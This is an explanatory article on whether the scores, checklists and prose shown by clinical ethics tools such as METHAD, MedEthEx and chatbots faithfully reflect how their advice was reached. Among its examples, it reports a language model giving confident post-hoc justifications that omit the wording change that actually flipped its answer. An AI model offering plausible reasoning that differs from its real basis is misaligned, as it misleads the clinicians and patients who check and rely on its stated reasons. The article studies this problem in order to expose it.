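# Reasoning transparency in ethical decision tools: whether a displayed score or checklist reflects the real basis of a decision

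## What ethics tools display and what it means for a display to be faithful

An ethics tool is software that recommends or rates a course of action on ethical grounds. Some ethics tools are programs that researchers built for this purpose, mostly for use in hospitals. Others are general language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which a doctor or a relative asks for moral advice. Both kinds usually show something about their reasons along with the advice, such as a score, a list of principles or a few sentences of argument, and this is called the tool's display. A display may match the computation that produced the advice, or it may describe a different, plausible way of reaching the same answer, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the display alone.

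Most of the examples come from medicine. Hospitals refer hard moral cases to clinical ethics committees, whose work is labour-intensive and sometimes involves long waits, as Meier notes in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (2026). This has led to interest in software that could do some of this work.

### One refusal, three displays

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with heavy internal bleeding. She will probably recover with a blood transfusion and die without one. She is a Jehovah's Witness, understands what is at stake, and refuses the transfusion. The doctor on duty asks an ethics tool whether to transfuse her anyway.

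The meaning of a displayed score depends on its scale. METHAD, a research prototype from Munich, rates a planned treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), so a score of 0.27 would be fairly firm advice against the treatment. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to answer 60 short dilemmas with a yes or no, a confidence figure between 0 and 1, and a reason. Under their instructions, 0.27 meant very low confidence in the answer, whether it was yes or no.

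Another tool might show a checklist:

- Patient can decide for herself: yes
- Patient knows the likely consequences: yes
- Danger to anyone else: none
- Benefit to the patient: favours transfusion
- Respect for her autonomy: against transfusion
- Advice: do not transfuse

Where such a list records the conditions that the tool reports having applied, in order, it is a rule trail.

A language model would more likely produce a paragraph, which might read, "The patient has capacity and has understood the danger. Nobody else's life depends on her treatment. Her right to decide about her own body therefore outweighs the medical benefit, and the team should offer alternatives to blood and keep her comfortable."

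All three displays borrow from principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed around four principles. Beneficence means that clinicians should promote the patient's welfare, and non-maleficence means that they should not harm her. Respect for autonomy protects her right to make informed decisions about her own body. Justice concerns the fair distribution of care. According to Meier, the principles are attractive because a committee can use them without first settling whether consequences or duties are the foundation of morality. The principles have no fixed ranking, so someone has to weigh them when they conflict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) accepts that reasonable people may weigh them differently.

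The transfusion case is easier than most. When an adult with full decision-making capacity refuses treatment and the refusal endangers only her, Meier treats her autonomy as decisive, even if she dies. If the refusal also endangers an unborn child, the question is open.

A program can sort almost any advice under the headings of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice after producing it, so an entry under each heading is weak evidence that the program used those principles to reach the advice.

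### Which tools exist

Very few purpose-built ethics tools exist outside the papers that propose them. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 44 publications. Five AI tools came up in them. Developers had built one, METHAD, as a proof of concept, and had used it only in hypothetical settings. The other four were proposals:

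- the Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the patient's characteristics and data on what other people prefer
- the Autonomy Algorithm, which would do the same from health records and social media
- an algorithm to predict whether a patient would want resuscitation in an emergency
- an algorithm to assess risk when surgeons select patients for major operations, with the aim of removing bias from the choice

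Only METHAD clearly fits the definition of an ethics tool. A preference predictor addresses the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and leaves the moral decision to people, although its prediction would presumably influence them heavily. Benzinger and colleagues also mention MedEthEx, an older adviser that ran on conventional algorithms. Its developers introduced it in 2006, and it never got past testing.

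Purpose-built ethics tools have developed slowly since. Meier, who helped to develop METHAD, still recommends leaving real decisions to humans for now and using such systems for training. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original predictor, which relied on population-level data. Earp told Kusterbeck, in an undated trade-press interview, that a version personalised to the individual patient was "still mostly theoretical" and that a prototype was under way. Experts told Ars Technica that no hospital had yet deployed an "AI surrogate" of this sort, though one researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, was taking first steps towards a pilot in the United States. None of these accounts describes a purpose-built ethics tool in routine use with patients.

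Language models, by contrast, need no installation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar treat AI moral advisers as already in use. A trade-press article, *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, reports such use among clinicians. It quotes a hospital ethicist, Krohmal, who thinks the tools can help to spot issues but wants questions about a specific patient to go to an ethicist or a committee. So the ethics tool a doctor is most likely to encounter now is probably a general chatbot.

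This leaves little evidence of how users respond. Only one of the 44 publications in the 2023 review drew on empirical research, and Benzinger and colleagues found almost no discussion of how people interact with the tools and little about whether anyone can explain the output. Most experiments on users come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or information, and mainly from its diagnostic uses. Doctors may respond to a moral score as they do to a diagnostic score, but researchers would have to test this.

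### Faithfulness and plausibility

The basis of a decision is the set of inputs and computing steps that produced the output and would have changed it had they been different. If the tool advises against transfusing the woman but would have advised transfusion had she consented, her refusal is part of the basis. When two facts are each sufficient, testing them one at a time can miss both. For example, a tool might advise against transfusion given either a spoken refusal or a signed directive. If the woman has provided both, removing one doesn't change the advice, and only removing both shows that they mattered.

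A display is faithful to the degree that it matches the basis of the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The medical literature tends to use the word "explainability" for both. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes one definition that requires a person to be able to reconstruct why the system produced its output, and another that requires the system to justify that output adequately. These requirements are different, since a lawyer can justify a verdict well without knowing why the jury reached it.

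A diagnostic example from Hildt's article shows that a display's plausibility is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Researchers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia, and each classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. They then applied LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single prediction to estimate which parts of the scan influenced it. The regions LIME identified overlapped somewhat but differed from network to network. Hildt finds this counterintuitive because medical knowledge suggests that the regions should be much the same each time. The networks may really have relied on different cues, in which case the display could be accurate, or LIME's approximation may be off, and we can't tell which from medical common sense.

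In the opposite case, a display reads well but omits what mattered. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, provides an example. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, whether a surgeon could go ahead with a non-emergency operation on a nine-year-old girl whose teacher had brought her in with a broken elbow. The model answered yes, and the text under its "Thought Process" heading argued from the surgeon's duty to act in the patient's best interest. The researchers then reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority. This time the model answered no, and its "Thought Process" was based on the girl being a minor whose guardians must consent.

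The case gave her age both times, but the wording of the question changed. By the definition above, that wording is part of the basis. Neither display mentioned it, though both read like good ethics-textbook prose. This is one published exchange, and language models can vary between identical runs, so chance may have contributed to the flip.

The order of the text also matters. In that exchange the "Thought Process" came after the answer, as did the reason in the format that Mitsuyama and colleagues prescribed. Text that follows an answer cannot have caused it. It is a post-hoc explanation, a justification produced once the answer is fixed, and can at most report the causes correctly. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, could at least be part of the basis. Meier warns that chatbots' justifications need not reflect why they gave a particular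 answer. Agreement on a verdict is also weak evidence of the basis for it. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the stated reasons in seven dilemmas where all five models had answered no, and the main justifications differed materially in two.

### Complete, right, understood

A display can be accurate in everything it shows and still be incomplete. It is complete only if it shows the whole basis of the decision. The bare score of 0.27 is about as incomplete as a display can be, since it shows the result of the weighing and nothing that went into it. A full record of a language model's computation would omit nothing, but no one could read it. Any usable display of a large model therefore has to leave things out, and what it leaves out can mislead. For example, if the woman's age counted but the checklist lists only her capacity and her refusal, each line may be true and the reader will still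 misunderstand the decision.

Whether the advice is right is a separate question, and researchers mostly test that one. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one of the 69 papers examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard. Only 33 asked for a justification. The standard is also open to dispute. Mugu and colleagues used the majority view of five physicians, while Mitsuyama and colleagues declined to set correct answers for their dilemmas.

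Two versions of the transfusion case show that whether a display is faithful is separate from whether the decision is right. Suppose a tool recommends transfusing the woman against her will and displays the rule that any treatment with a large benefit and a small risk should be recommended. If the tool did apply that rule, the display is faithful, but the decision is bad. (METHAD had learned something close to this rule early in its training, according to Meier.) Now suppose a second tool advises respecting her refusal and displays the reason that a competent adult's refusal is binding, but the deciding factor in its computation was that she is 71 and it assigns less value to treating older patients. The advice is right, but the display is unfaithful. The second tool would recommend transfusing a 30-year-old with the same faith and the same refusal.

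A faithful display can still mislead users who misunderstand its terms, even if every statement in it is true. Hildt objects that when METHAD indicates that "autonomy" weighed heavily, it does not specify what autonomy means in the case at hand, and that users from different backgrounds may interpret the word differently.

### Automation bias

People do not always inspect a display before acting on the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the user misses something because the system did not flag it.

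SciTechDaily's *This One Twist Was Enough to Fool ChatGPT* reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York altered the familiar dilemma of religious parents who refuse a transfusion for their child, so that the parents had already agreed. Many language models still recommended overriding the refusal. A doctor who took that advice and asked the hospital's lawyers for a court order, without rereading the notes, would commit an error of commission. An error of omission could occur if a checklist program that alerts staff to advance directives failed to find one that a clerk had filed under the patient's former name. The doctor would take the absence of an alert as an all-clear, and nobody would open the paper file.

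Users can also err by ignoring good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. The software caught more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The lack of explanation with the alerts and the many false alarms may have contributed, but no study has looked into the reasons. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a display is supposed to help users tell the difference.

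### Why the match matters

Hildt reports that some writers doubt that medical AI needs explanations at all, and she concedes that empirical data on the benefits are scarce. The doubters have a decent case for diagnosis, since a biopsy can eventually show whether the software was right. But no test can show whether it was right to override a patient's refusal, so the reasons are most of what can be checked in moral advice.

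If the woman's family contests advice to transfuse her, they need to know which fact or which weighing to dispute. If the display cites doubts about her capacity, they will bring a psychiatrist's report. But that report will change nothing if her age or a quirk of wording actually drove the output.

A faithful display makes errors easier to find. In the Mount Sinai case, a justification that cited "the parents' refusal" would have revealed the mistake to anyone who had read the notes, while one that cited only the child's best interests would have sounded better but hidden it. Clinicians and developers both need faithful displays to check that the software relies on the right factors.

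Hildt thinks it unfair to hold clinicians accountable for harm from decisions based on output that nobody could explain to them. An unfaithful display arguably puts them in a worse position than no display, because the reasons it gives them to examine and approve are not the real basis of the output. A doctor who reads the displayed explanation, finds it sound and acts on it has done roughly what one would ask of her. If she would have rejected the real basis on sight, much of the responsibility seems to belong to whoever built the tool or chose to install it, but nobody can make that argument without a way to find out what the real basis was.

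## Scores computed from weighted ethical principles

METHAD, the Munich prototype that rates a treatment from 0 to 1, is small enough to examine part by part. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes how it turns the facts of a case into a score and where it went wrong in testing. Its only advice is that score, so users have to ask how much they can learn from a number like 0.93 about what went into it.

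### From the form to the score

The user first enters twenty facts about the patient and the planned treatment in a form. After some questions on current health, the user enters how much the treatment would lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and how she would probably fare without treatment. A slider shows whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. Another page covers possible losses in length or quality of life, how likely they are, and how willing she is to take the risk. Under autonomy, the user enters whether she is of age and rates her capacity to decide on a four-step scale from not capable to fully capable. The user also rates how well any advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows her wishes.

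No page covers justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. Theories of fair distribution differ, as do national health systems, so Meier and colleagues would have had to take a side to include it. Because they left it out, the user has to decide separately whether a treatment costs too much.

The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named nodes with weighted one-way connections between them. It is called "fuzzy" because a node can take any value between 0 and 1, not just true or false. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts, such as whether the patient is of age, others for concepts such as autonomy, and one for the recommendation. A connection's weight is positive if an increase in the first node raises the second, as with decision-making capacity and autonomy, and negative if it lowers the second, as with a loss in quality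 of life and non-maleficence.

The network's 21 nodes are too few for 20 answers, three principles and a recommendation to have one each. The program presumably merges some answers before they enter the network, perhaps by multiplying a gain by its likelihood, but the article's text does not explain how. Any such merging is part of the basis of the decision, even though it happens outside the network.

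The calculation runs in steps. At each step, every node takes the current values of the nodes that feed it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, and adds up the results. It then puts the sum through an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the logistic function, a common choice, this is:

new value = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

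Here the x's are the values of the feeding nodes and the w's are the weights. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives a value near 1, and a large negative sum gives a value near 0. The nodes pass on their new values, and the step repeats until the values stop changing. The score is the recommendation node's final value. Meier and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as approval of the treatment and a lower score as advice against it.

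The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect, but a genetic algorithm set the 54 weights. It starts with random sets of weights and measures how close each set's scores come to the answers the developers want. It then combines the best sets into new ones, occasionally adds random changes, and repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

Meier and colleagues wanted METHAD to rely on an advance directive when a patient cannot decide, then on a surrogate, and on benefit and harm alone when nobody knows what the patient would want. They describe this ordering as something the algorithm "should" learn, but whether the finished network did learn it depends on its weights.

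### Sixty-nine cases and their labels

Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections and gave each a label, the answer wanted from the tool. The label was the book's preferred solution if there was one. Otherwise, their institute's ethics team in Munich specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments as a source of labels because courts consider factors that are irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey question cannot include the detail of a clinical case.

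Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with software that finds lung cancer on scans. That software can outperform radiologists because its training includes cancers that radiologists missed and later evidence confirmed. Ethics has no such later evidence, so a program trained on committee verdicts can at best match a committee. The three authors also consider the training cases rather obvious, and doubt that trade-offs learned from them carry over to hard cases, such as whether to put a child through months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. IEAI's *METHAD*, a page from the Munich institute that funded the project, describes a plan to test the prototype on "new, but similar cases", which would not settle that doubt.

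Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits. Because a genetic algorithm gives somewhat different weights each time it runs, they trained ten models per split and averaged the results. METHAD agreed with the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Its scores deviated from the labels by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing.

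Agreement depends only on whether the output and the label fall on the same side of 0.5, while deviation measures the distance between them. An output of 0.45 against a label of 0.6 is 0.15 off but counts as wrong, because the label is on the side that means treatment is approved and the output is not. An output of 0.55 against a label of 1.0 counts as right, although it is 0.45 off. A tool could therefore have high agreement even if its scores are a poor measure of how strong the case for treatment is.

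The test results also varied a lot by type of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Mean deviation in testing | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
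| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.30 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 0.23 | 75% |

These figures come from few cases. A test set held about 23, so 75% means roughly 17 of them, and the mental-health figure rests on three. Meier and colleagues do not give the share of labels that favoured treatment, so it is hard to know how much better 75% is than the accuracy of a program that always recommends treatment. They say that refining the recommendations would require hundreds more cases, and that the study only tested whether the approach could work in principle.

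The mean deviation in testing was 0.23, so every score between 0.27 and 0.73 lies within one average error of the 0.5 threshold. Meier and colleagues present the graded output as a way to flag borderline cases for closer scrutiny, but by this measure almost half the scale is borderline.

In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object that the output has no neutral midpoint, which they think tilts the results towards intervention. The threshold favours treatment only at exactly 0.5, but the S-shaped function gives that value when a node's inputs cancel out, so a perfectly balanced case would count as approval. They also suspect that the inputs add to the tilt, because they think the inputs evaluate outcomes twice, as benefits and again as harms, and leave out fairness. They don't test either suspicion, though METHAD's most conspicuous error did lean towards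 treatment.

### The competent refusals

That error concerned patients like the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion. When fully competent patients turned down highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's scores for treating them anyway were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. If the label was 0.1, for example, the score would have been between 0.4 and 0.7. Only some errors of that size cross the threshold, so counting right and wrong answers would have revealed only part of the problem.

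Meier and colleagues trace the error to the training cases. In many of them, treatment offered a high chance of a much longer life, good quality of life and negligible side effects, and the label strongly favoured it. Meier adds in his 2026 article that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and benefit favoured the same decision in the vast majority of cases. A genetic algorithm only compares scores with labels, so if benefit and the patient's wish nearly always agree, weights that rely on either one will fit the labels about equally well.

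The developers repaired this by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. They had already been varying other cases, changing one value at a time so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered. In testing, refusals of treatment had the highest agreement of any category, at 92%. Meier and colleagues publish no figures from before the repair, so it is unclear how much of that agreement is due to it.

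The repair also depended on the developers already knowing the right answer. Most ethicists consider competent refusal settled, so the team immediately saw that the scores looked wrong. If the weights had similarly confused two factors in a type of case that nobody thought to include, or one where the right answer is disputed, the problem could have gone unnoticed.

### Two weightings behind one score

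Two different bases can produce the same score, as in a hypothetical tool much simpler than METHAD, with three inputs and no intermediate nodes. For the transfusion case, the benefit is 0.9, the harm is 0.1, and the patient's wish is +1 if she consents and −1 if she refuses. The tool multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies the logistic function. Developer A arrived at weights of 2, −2 and 1 for benefit, harm and wish, and developer B at 1, −1 and 1.8.

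| | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (0.9) | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Harm (0.1) | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wish, if she consents | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Sum and score with consent | 2.6, score 0.93 | 2.6, score 0.93 |
| Wish, if she refuses | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Sum and score with refusal | 0.6, score 0.65 | −1.0, score 0.27 |

For a consenting patient, both tools correctly calculate a score of 0.93, but A's score comes mostly from the medical benefit and B's mostly from her consent. A doctor who saw only consenting patients with these facts could use either tool for years without noticing a difference. If a patient refuses, A advises treating her against her will, while B advises not treating her.

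Weightings A and B amount to different moral policies. Under A, a refusal prevails only if the benefit minus the harm is less than 0.5, so a sufficiently useful treatment always overrides the refusal. Under B, a refusal prevails whatever the benefit, because the maximum benefit adds only 1 and the refusal subtracts 1.8.

B, however, approves a treatment with no benefit and the maximum harm if the patient demands it. Its sum is 0 − 1 + 1.8 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. A's sum is −1, which gives a score of 0.27. Medical ethics generally gives patients a strong right to refuse treatment but no equally strong right to demand it, and a single weight on "the patient's wish" cannot capture this difference. In a weighted sum, enough of one consideration can outweigh any other. The sum can imitate a veto only through a very large weight, which then also applies in cases where nobody wanted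 a veto. METHAD has more nodes and could in principle distinguish refusals from demands. In testing, it reached only 60% agreement on requests for futile treatment, though nobody has shown that the repair for refusals contributed to this.

### What the weights reveal

One can look inside a network like this. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) claim "a high degree of interpretability" for it in their technical paper on METHAD, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues write that METHAD makes explicit which principles are involved and how much weight each receives, whereas people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they came from. They think this could help a committee even when it rejects METHAD's advice. If the members believe that beneficence should count for more than it does in the network, they have learned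 something about their own reasons and can explain it to the patient.

This works well for the invented tools. Anyone who reads the weights can see how A and B differ without running any cases. Someone without access to the weights could work them out by changing one fact of a case and comparing the outputs (a counterfactual test). The S-shaped function is reversible, so scores of 0.93 and 0.65 correspond to sums of about 2.6 and 0.6. Switching from consent to refusal changed the sum by 2, which is twice the weight on the wish, so that weight is 1. The same calculation for B gives 1.8. One more run with a different level of harm would separate the other two weights.

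The weights in METHAD's network are harder to interpret, partly because a weight is different from a contribution. A's weights on benefit and harm are equally large, but in the transfusion case the benefit contributes 1.8 to the sum and the harm only 0.2, because the weight on harm is multiplied by a small amount of harm. A patient's family would want to know the contributions, which change from case to case even though the weights don't. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues imagine the tool specifying how heavily it weighed autonomy against beneficence to reach a particular conclusion. In METHAD, someone would have to calculate that from the node values and the connections along every route to the output.

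Even then, the result would depend on the other facts. Switching the wish under A always changes the sum by 2, but this changes the score more near the middle of the curve, where it is steeper. From a starting sum of 2.6, the score drops from 0.93 to 0.65, a change of 0.28. From a starting sum of 1, it drops from 0.73 to 0.27, a change of 0.46. A statement such as "autonomy accounted for 40% of the score" therefore has no fixed meaning without a rule for measuring the share.

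A node's name may also misdescribe what its value measures. A designer named one node "autonomy", and capacity and age feed into it. But the training compared only the final recommendation with a label, and no ethicist specified how high the autonomy node should be in each case. The genetic algorithm could select any weights that produced good final scores, including weights that give the node a value no ethicist would recognise as the degree of autonomy at stake. Meier and colleagues suggest comparing the sign and strength of each connection with what ethicists expect. This would catch obvious errors, such as a negative weight from capacity to autonomy, but could miss subtler distortions spread over several connections that each look reasonable.

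The published results are averages over thirty networks, ten for each of three splits, so it is also unclear which network's weights to inspect. Each training set contained about 46 of the 69 cases, fewer than the number of weights to find. The added variations would have narrowed the possible weights, but probably not to a single set, so thirty networks with similar scores may well balance the principles differently, as A and B do. The article does not report how much the thirty networks' weights differed. If they differed a lot, an ethicist who approved one network's weights would have learned little about the others.

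Weights cannot show a fact that the form leaves out. Meier and colleagues give the example of a form without a question about lost quality of life. The network would learn to recommend any treatment that adds enough life, provided the patient consents, even if the patient would spend the extra year in excruciating pain. Each of its weights could still look sensible. A fact can also influence the recommendation through a question about something else. A 71-year-old usually has fewer years to gain from a treatment than a 30-year-old, so a network could favour younger patients through the question about life expectancy without any connection labelled "old age".

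METHAD is still not a black box, because its fixed network of 21 nodes always gives the same score for the same answers, and anyone with a copy can change an answer and see the effect on the score. But Meier and colleagues themselves expect it to remain more opaque than a good discussion among skilled clinical ethicists.

### Captions that read like deliberation

METHAD has a second kind of display, a diagram that traces the calculation and shows how the principles are weighed in each case. Meier and colleagues plotted these diagrams for three example cases and count them among the system's transparency features. The project page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, *METHAD*, lets visitors click through the same examples.

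A doctor reading the captions would picture someone who considers one thing first, then remembers another and thinks again. When a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, METHAD calculates that the benefits would be enormous, "visible as an initial spike", and "eventually" recommends withholding treatment after "figuring in" her full capacity. When a patient with limited capacity requests a treatment that would probably not extend her life, METHAD "begins by analyzing the patient's wishes" and "ultimately" advises against the treatment after taking its futility into account.

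All the answers from the form are in the network from the start, and every node updates at every step. In the refusal case, the patient's refusal was already in the network when the spike occurred, but its effect may not have reached the recommendation node yet, because an influence moves along one connection per step. According to Meier and colleagues' description, the autonomy node may act through another node that represents whether to follow the patient's preference. In that case, its effect would take an extra step to arrive.

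Tool B can illustrate how much such a delay can shape the apparent course of a decision. Suppose the patient refuses, and that benefit and harm connect directly to the output while the patient's wish goes through a relay node that passes it on unchanged one step later. The first step includes only benefit and harm, which sum to 0.8 and give a score of 0.69. The refusal arrives at the second step, and the score falls to 0.27. If instead the wish connects directly and benefit and harm go through the relay, the first score is 0.14, from a sum of −1.8, and the second is again 0.27.

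The first curve could be captioned "recognises the great benefit, then defers to the patient's refusal", and the second something like "starts from the refusal, then softens in view of the benefit". The facts, the weights and the final score are the same in both cases, and only the wiring differs. Changing the order would not have changed the advice, so the order is not part of the basis of the decision.

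It is unclear whether METHAD's own spike has this cause, because loops in a network and the starting values of its nodes can also produce early swings. The two captions attribute the early movement to different facts, benefit in one case and the patient's wishes in the other, although the shortest route from a given input to the output is the same in every case. The network itself may produce a similar rise in many cases, with the caption naming whichever fact happened to favour treatment. One could test this by removing the patient's request from the second case and checking whether the early part of the curve changes, but the developers do not report doing so.

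The plots alone can't justify captions about what METHAD considered first, although the curves may accurately record intermediate values. The early steps help to explain the result if a network can settle in more than one final state, because the starting values can determine which one it reaches. If the network always settles in the same state, the path it takes doesn't affect the score.

### Joining a score to an argument

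In his 2026 article, Meier discusses how METHAD compares with chatbots such as ChatGPT. He considers a numerical comparison difficult because chatbots receive cases and reply in prose, and he reports no results from a direct test. Both METHAD and ChatGPT have undervalued a competent patient's refusal of treatment, ChatGPT when researchers asked it about a woman who declined a caesarean.

Meier thinks the most important advantage of his own tool, METHAD, over its competitors is that it gives a definite answer. Companies often restrict chatbots with content policies, and many chatbots list arguments for both sides and leave the decision to the user. METHAD's advantage seems to have shrunk, though. Meier's evidence is the caesarean case from 2023, and the five newer models that Mitsuyama and colleagues tested gave yes-or-no answers when instructed to.

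He also argues that a chatbot's replies are not "causally grounded in moral reasons". METHAD may not do better, since its weights come from fitting other people's verdicts. Its clearer advantage is that it is easy to test.

Meier's ideal tool would give a definite numerical judgment and a verbal justification for it. He does not say how to keep the two consistent, and the obvious way to build such a tool would not ensure that they are.

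The obvious way to produce a written justification is to give a language model the facts of the case and the network's score, and ask it to write one. In the invented example with a consenting patient, the language model would receive the same information whether the score came from tool A or tool B: benefit 0.9, harm 0.1, consent, score 0.93. It could not tell that benefit contributed most under A and consent under B. It could stay vague and mention both, but if it named one as the main reason, the justification would be correct for only one of the tools. The text would agree with the score and could be very plausible, but it would be a post-hoc explanation by a system that had no access to the basis for the score.

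A more faithful design would build the text from each factor's contribution to the score. For B and a refusing patient, the program could print "The patient's refusal (−1.8) outweighed the expected benefit (+0.9)", using a fixed sentence for each factor. The text would be dull, but it would always match the calculation. For METHAD, the developers would first have to decide how to measure a contribution that passes through several nodes. They might set one answer at a time to a neutral value and record how much the score changes, but this would miss a fact's contribution whenever another fact was enough to produce the same score by itself.

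Another option is to let a language model write freely and then check its claims against the network. If the model writes that the consenting patient's consent was decisive, the program can switch consent to refusal and recalculate. The claim holds under B, where the score falls to 0.27, but under A the score falls only to 0.65, which is still approval, so the program should reject the text. To catch omissions, the program would also have to vary the facts that the text leaves out. Varying each of METHAD's twenty answers takes twenty reruns, and trying every pair takes another 190, which is very little computation for a network of 21 nodes.

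Such a check covers only what happens after the form is complete. Coin and Dubljević point out that many of the numbers are subjective, so the result would depend on who enters them. One doctor might rate the woman with the bleeding "fully capable" of deciding, while another, worried about blood loss and fear, chooses "moderately capable". If a language model filled in the form from the patient's notes, to spare the doctor twenty questions, it could make a similar judgment without anyone noticing. If that answer were wrong, the score could still be calculated correctly from it, and a justification that matched the network perfectly would repeat the mistake. The display would also need to show the twenty answers, so that someone who knows the patient could spot a wrong one.

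## Rule trails and checklists

A rule can state exactly what a weighted sum can only approximate, such as a competent patient's right to refuse treatment, and a program that decides by rules can print the ones it applied. MedEthEx, the older adviser that never got past testing, works this way. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe how they built it to answer only one question, which is whether a clinician should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind, with forced treatment excluded as an option.

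### Coding a refusal

The user rates both actions, accepting the patient's refusal and trying again, on three duties. On non-maleficence, an action gets −2 if it will probably lead to preventable severe harm and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. On beneficence, it gets −2 if the other action would probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly and +2 if it will probably do so itself. Autonomy has only three possible values. Trying again always gets −1, while accepting gets +2 if the clinician believes that the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

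For the woman who refuses a transfusion, the ratings would be:

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The program uses only the differences. The harm at stake and the benefit each have three levels, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous, which makes 18 possible cases.

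### Four examples and the rule they produced

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases, each with an answer they considered clear:

- A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs: accept.
- A man with a virus that will pass by itself refuses a drug that might ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about its safety: accept.
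- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months without much pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer: try again.
- A man refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, and his doctor puts the refusal down to depression: try again.

Swapping the two actions in each case gave four examples of a wrong preference. The program then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that holds for all the right examples and none of the wrong ones.

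*GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson's workshop paper on MedEthEx's successor, illustrates the search with a single duty. The preferred action is ahead by 2 on that duty in the right example and behind by 2 in the wrong one. The search starts from the most permissive condition, a difference of at least −2, which both examples meet. Raising the bound to −1 excludes the wrong example, so the search stops there. With several duties, raising the bounds may also exclude a right example, and the program then adds another clause to cover it. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the bounds of at least one clause.

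MedEthEx learned four clauses. Anderson and colleagues did not name them, so the names below are only descriptive.

| Clause | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | New cases covered, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | −4 | −4 | +3 | 9 |
| Low stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Harm | +1 | −4 | −2 | 6 |
| Benefit | −4 | +3 | −2 | 1 |

A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because no difference can be lower. In words, the clinician should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or mean losing a large benefit.

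No weighted sum of these differences could replace the rule. A weighted sum would let the religious patient's refusal prevail only if three times the weight on autonomy exceeded four times the combined weight on harm and benefit. It would have the doctor try again with the cancer patient only if the combined weight on harm and benefit exceeded the weight on autonomy. No set of positive weights satisfies both conditions.

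### The trail for the transfusion case

A program that applied this rule to the woman could print the following trail:

- Accept compared with try again: non-maleficence −4, beneficence −4, autonomy +3
- Full-autonomy clause, autonomy at least +3: met
- Low-stakes clause, non-maleficence at least −1: not met
- Harm clause, non-maleficence at least +1: not met
- Benefit clause, beneficence at least +3: not met
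- Advice: accept her refusal

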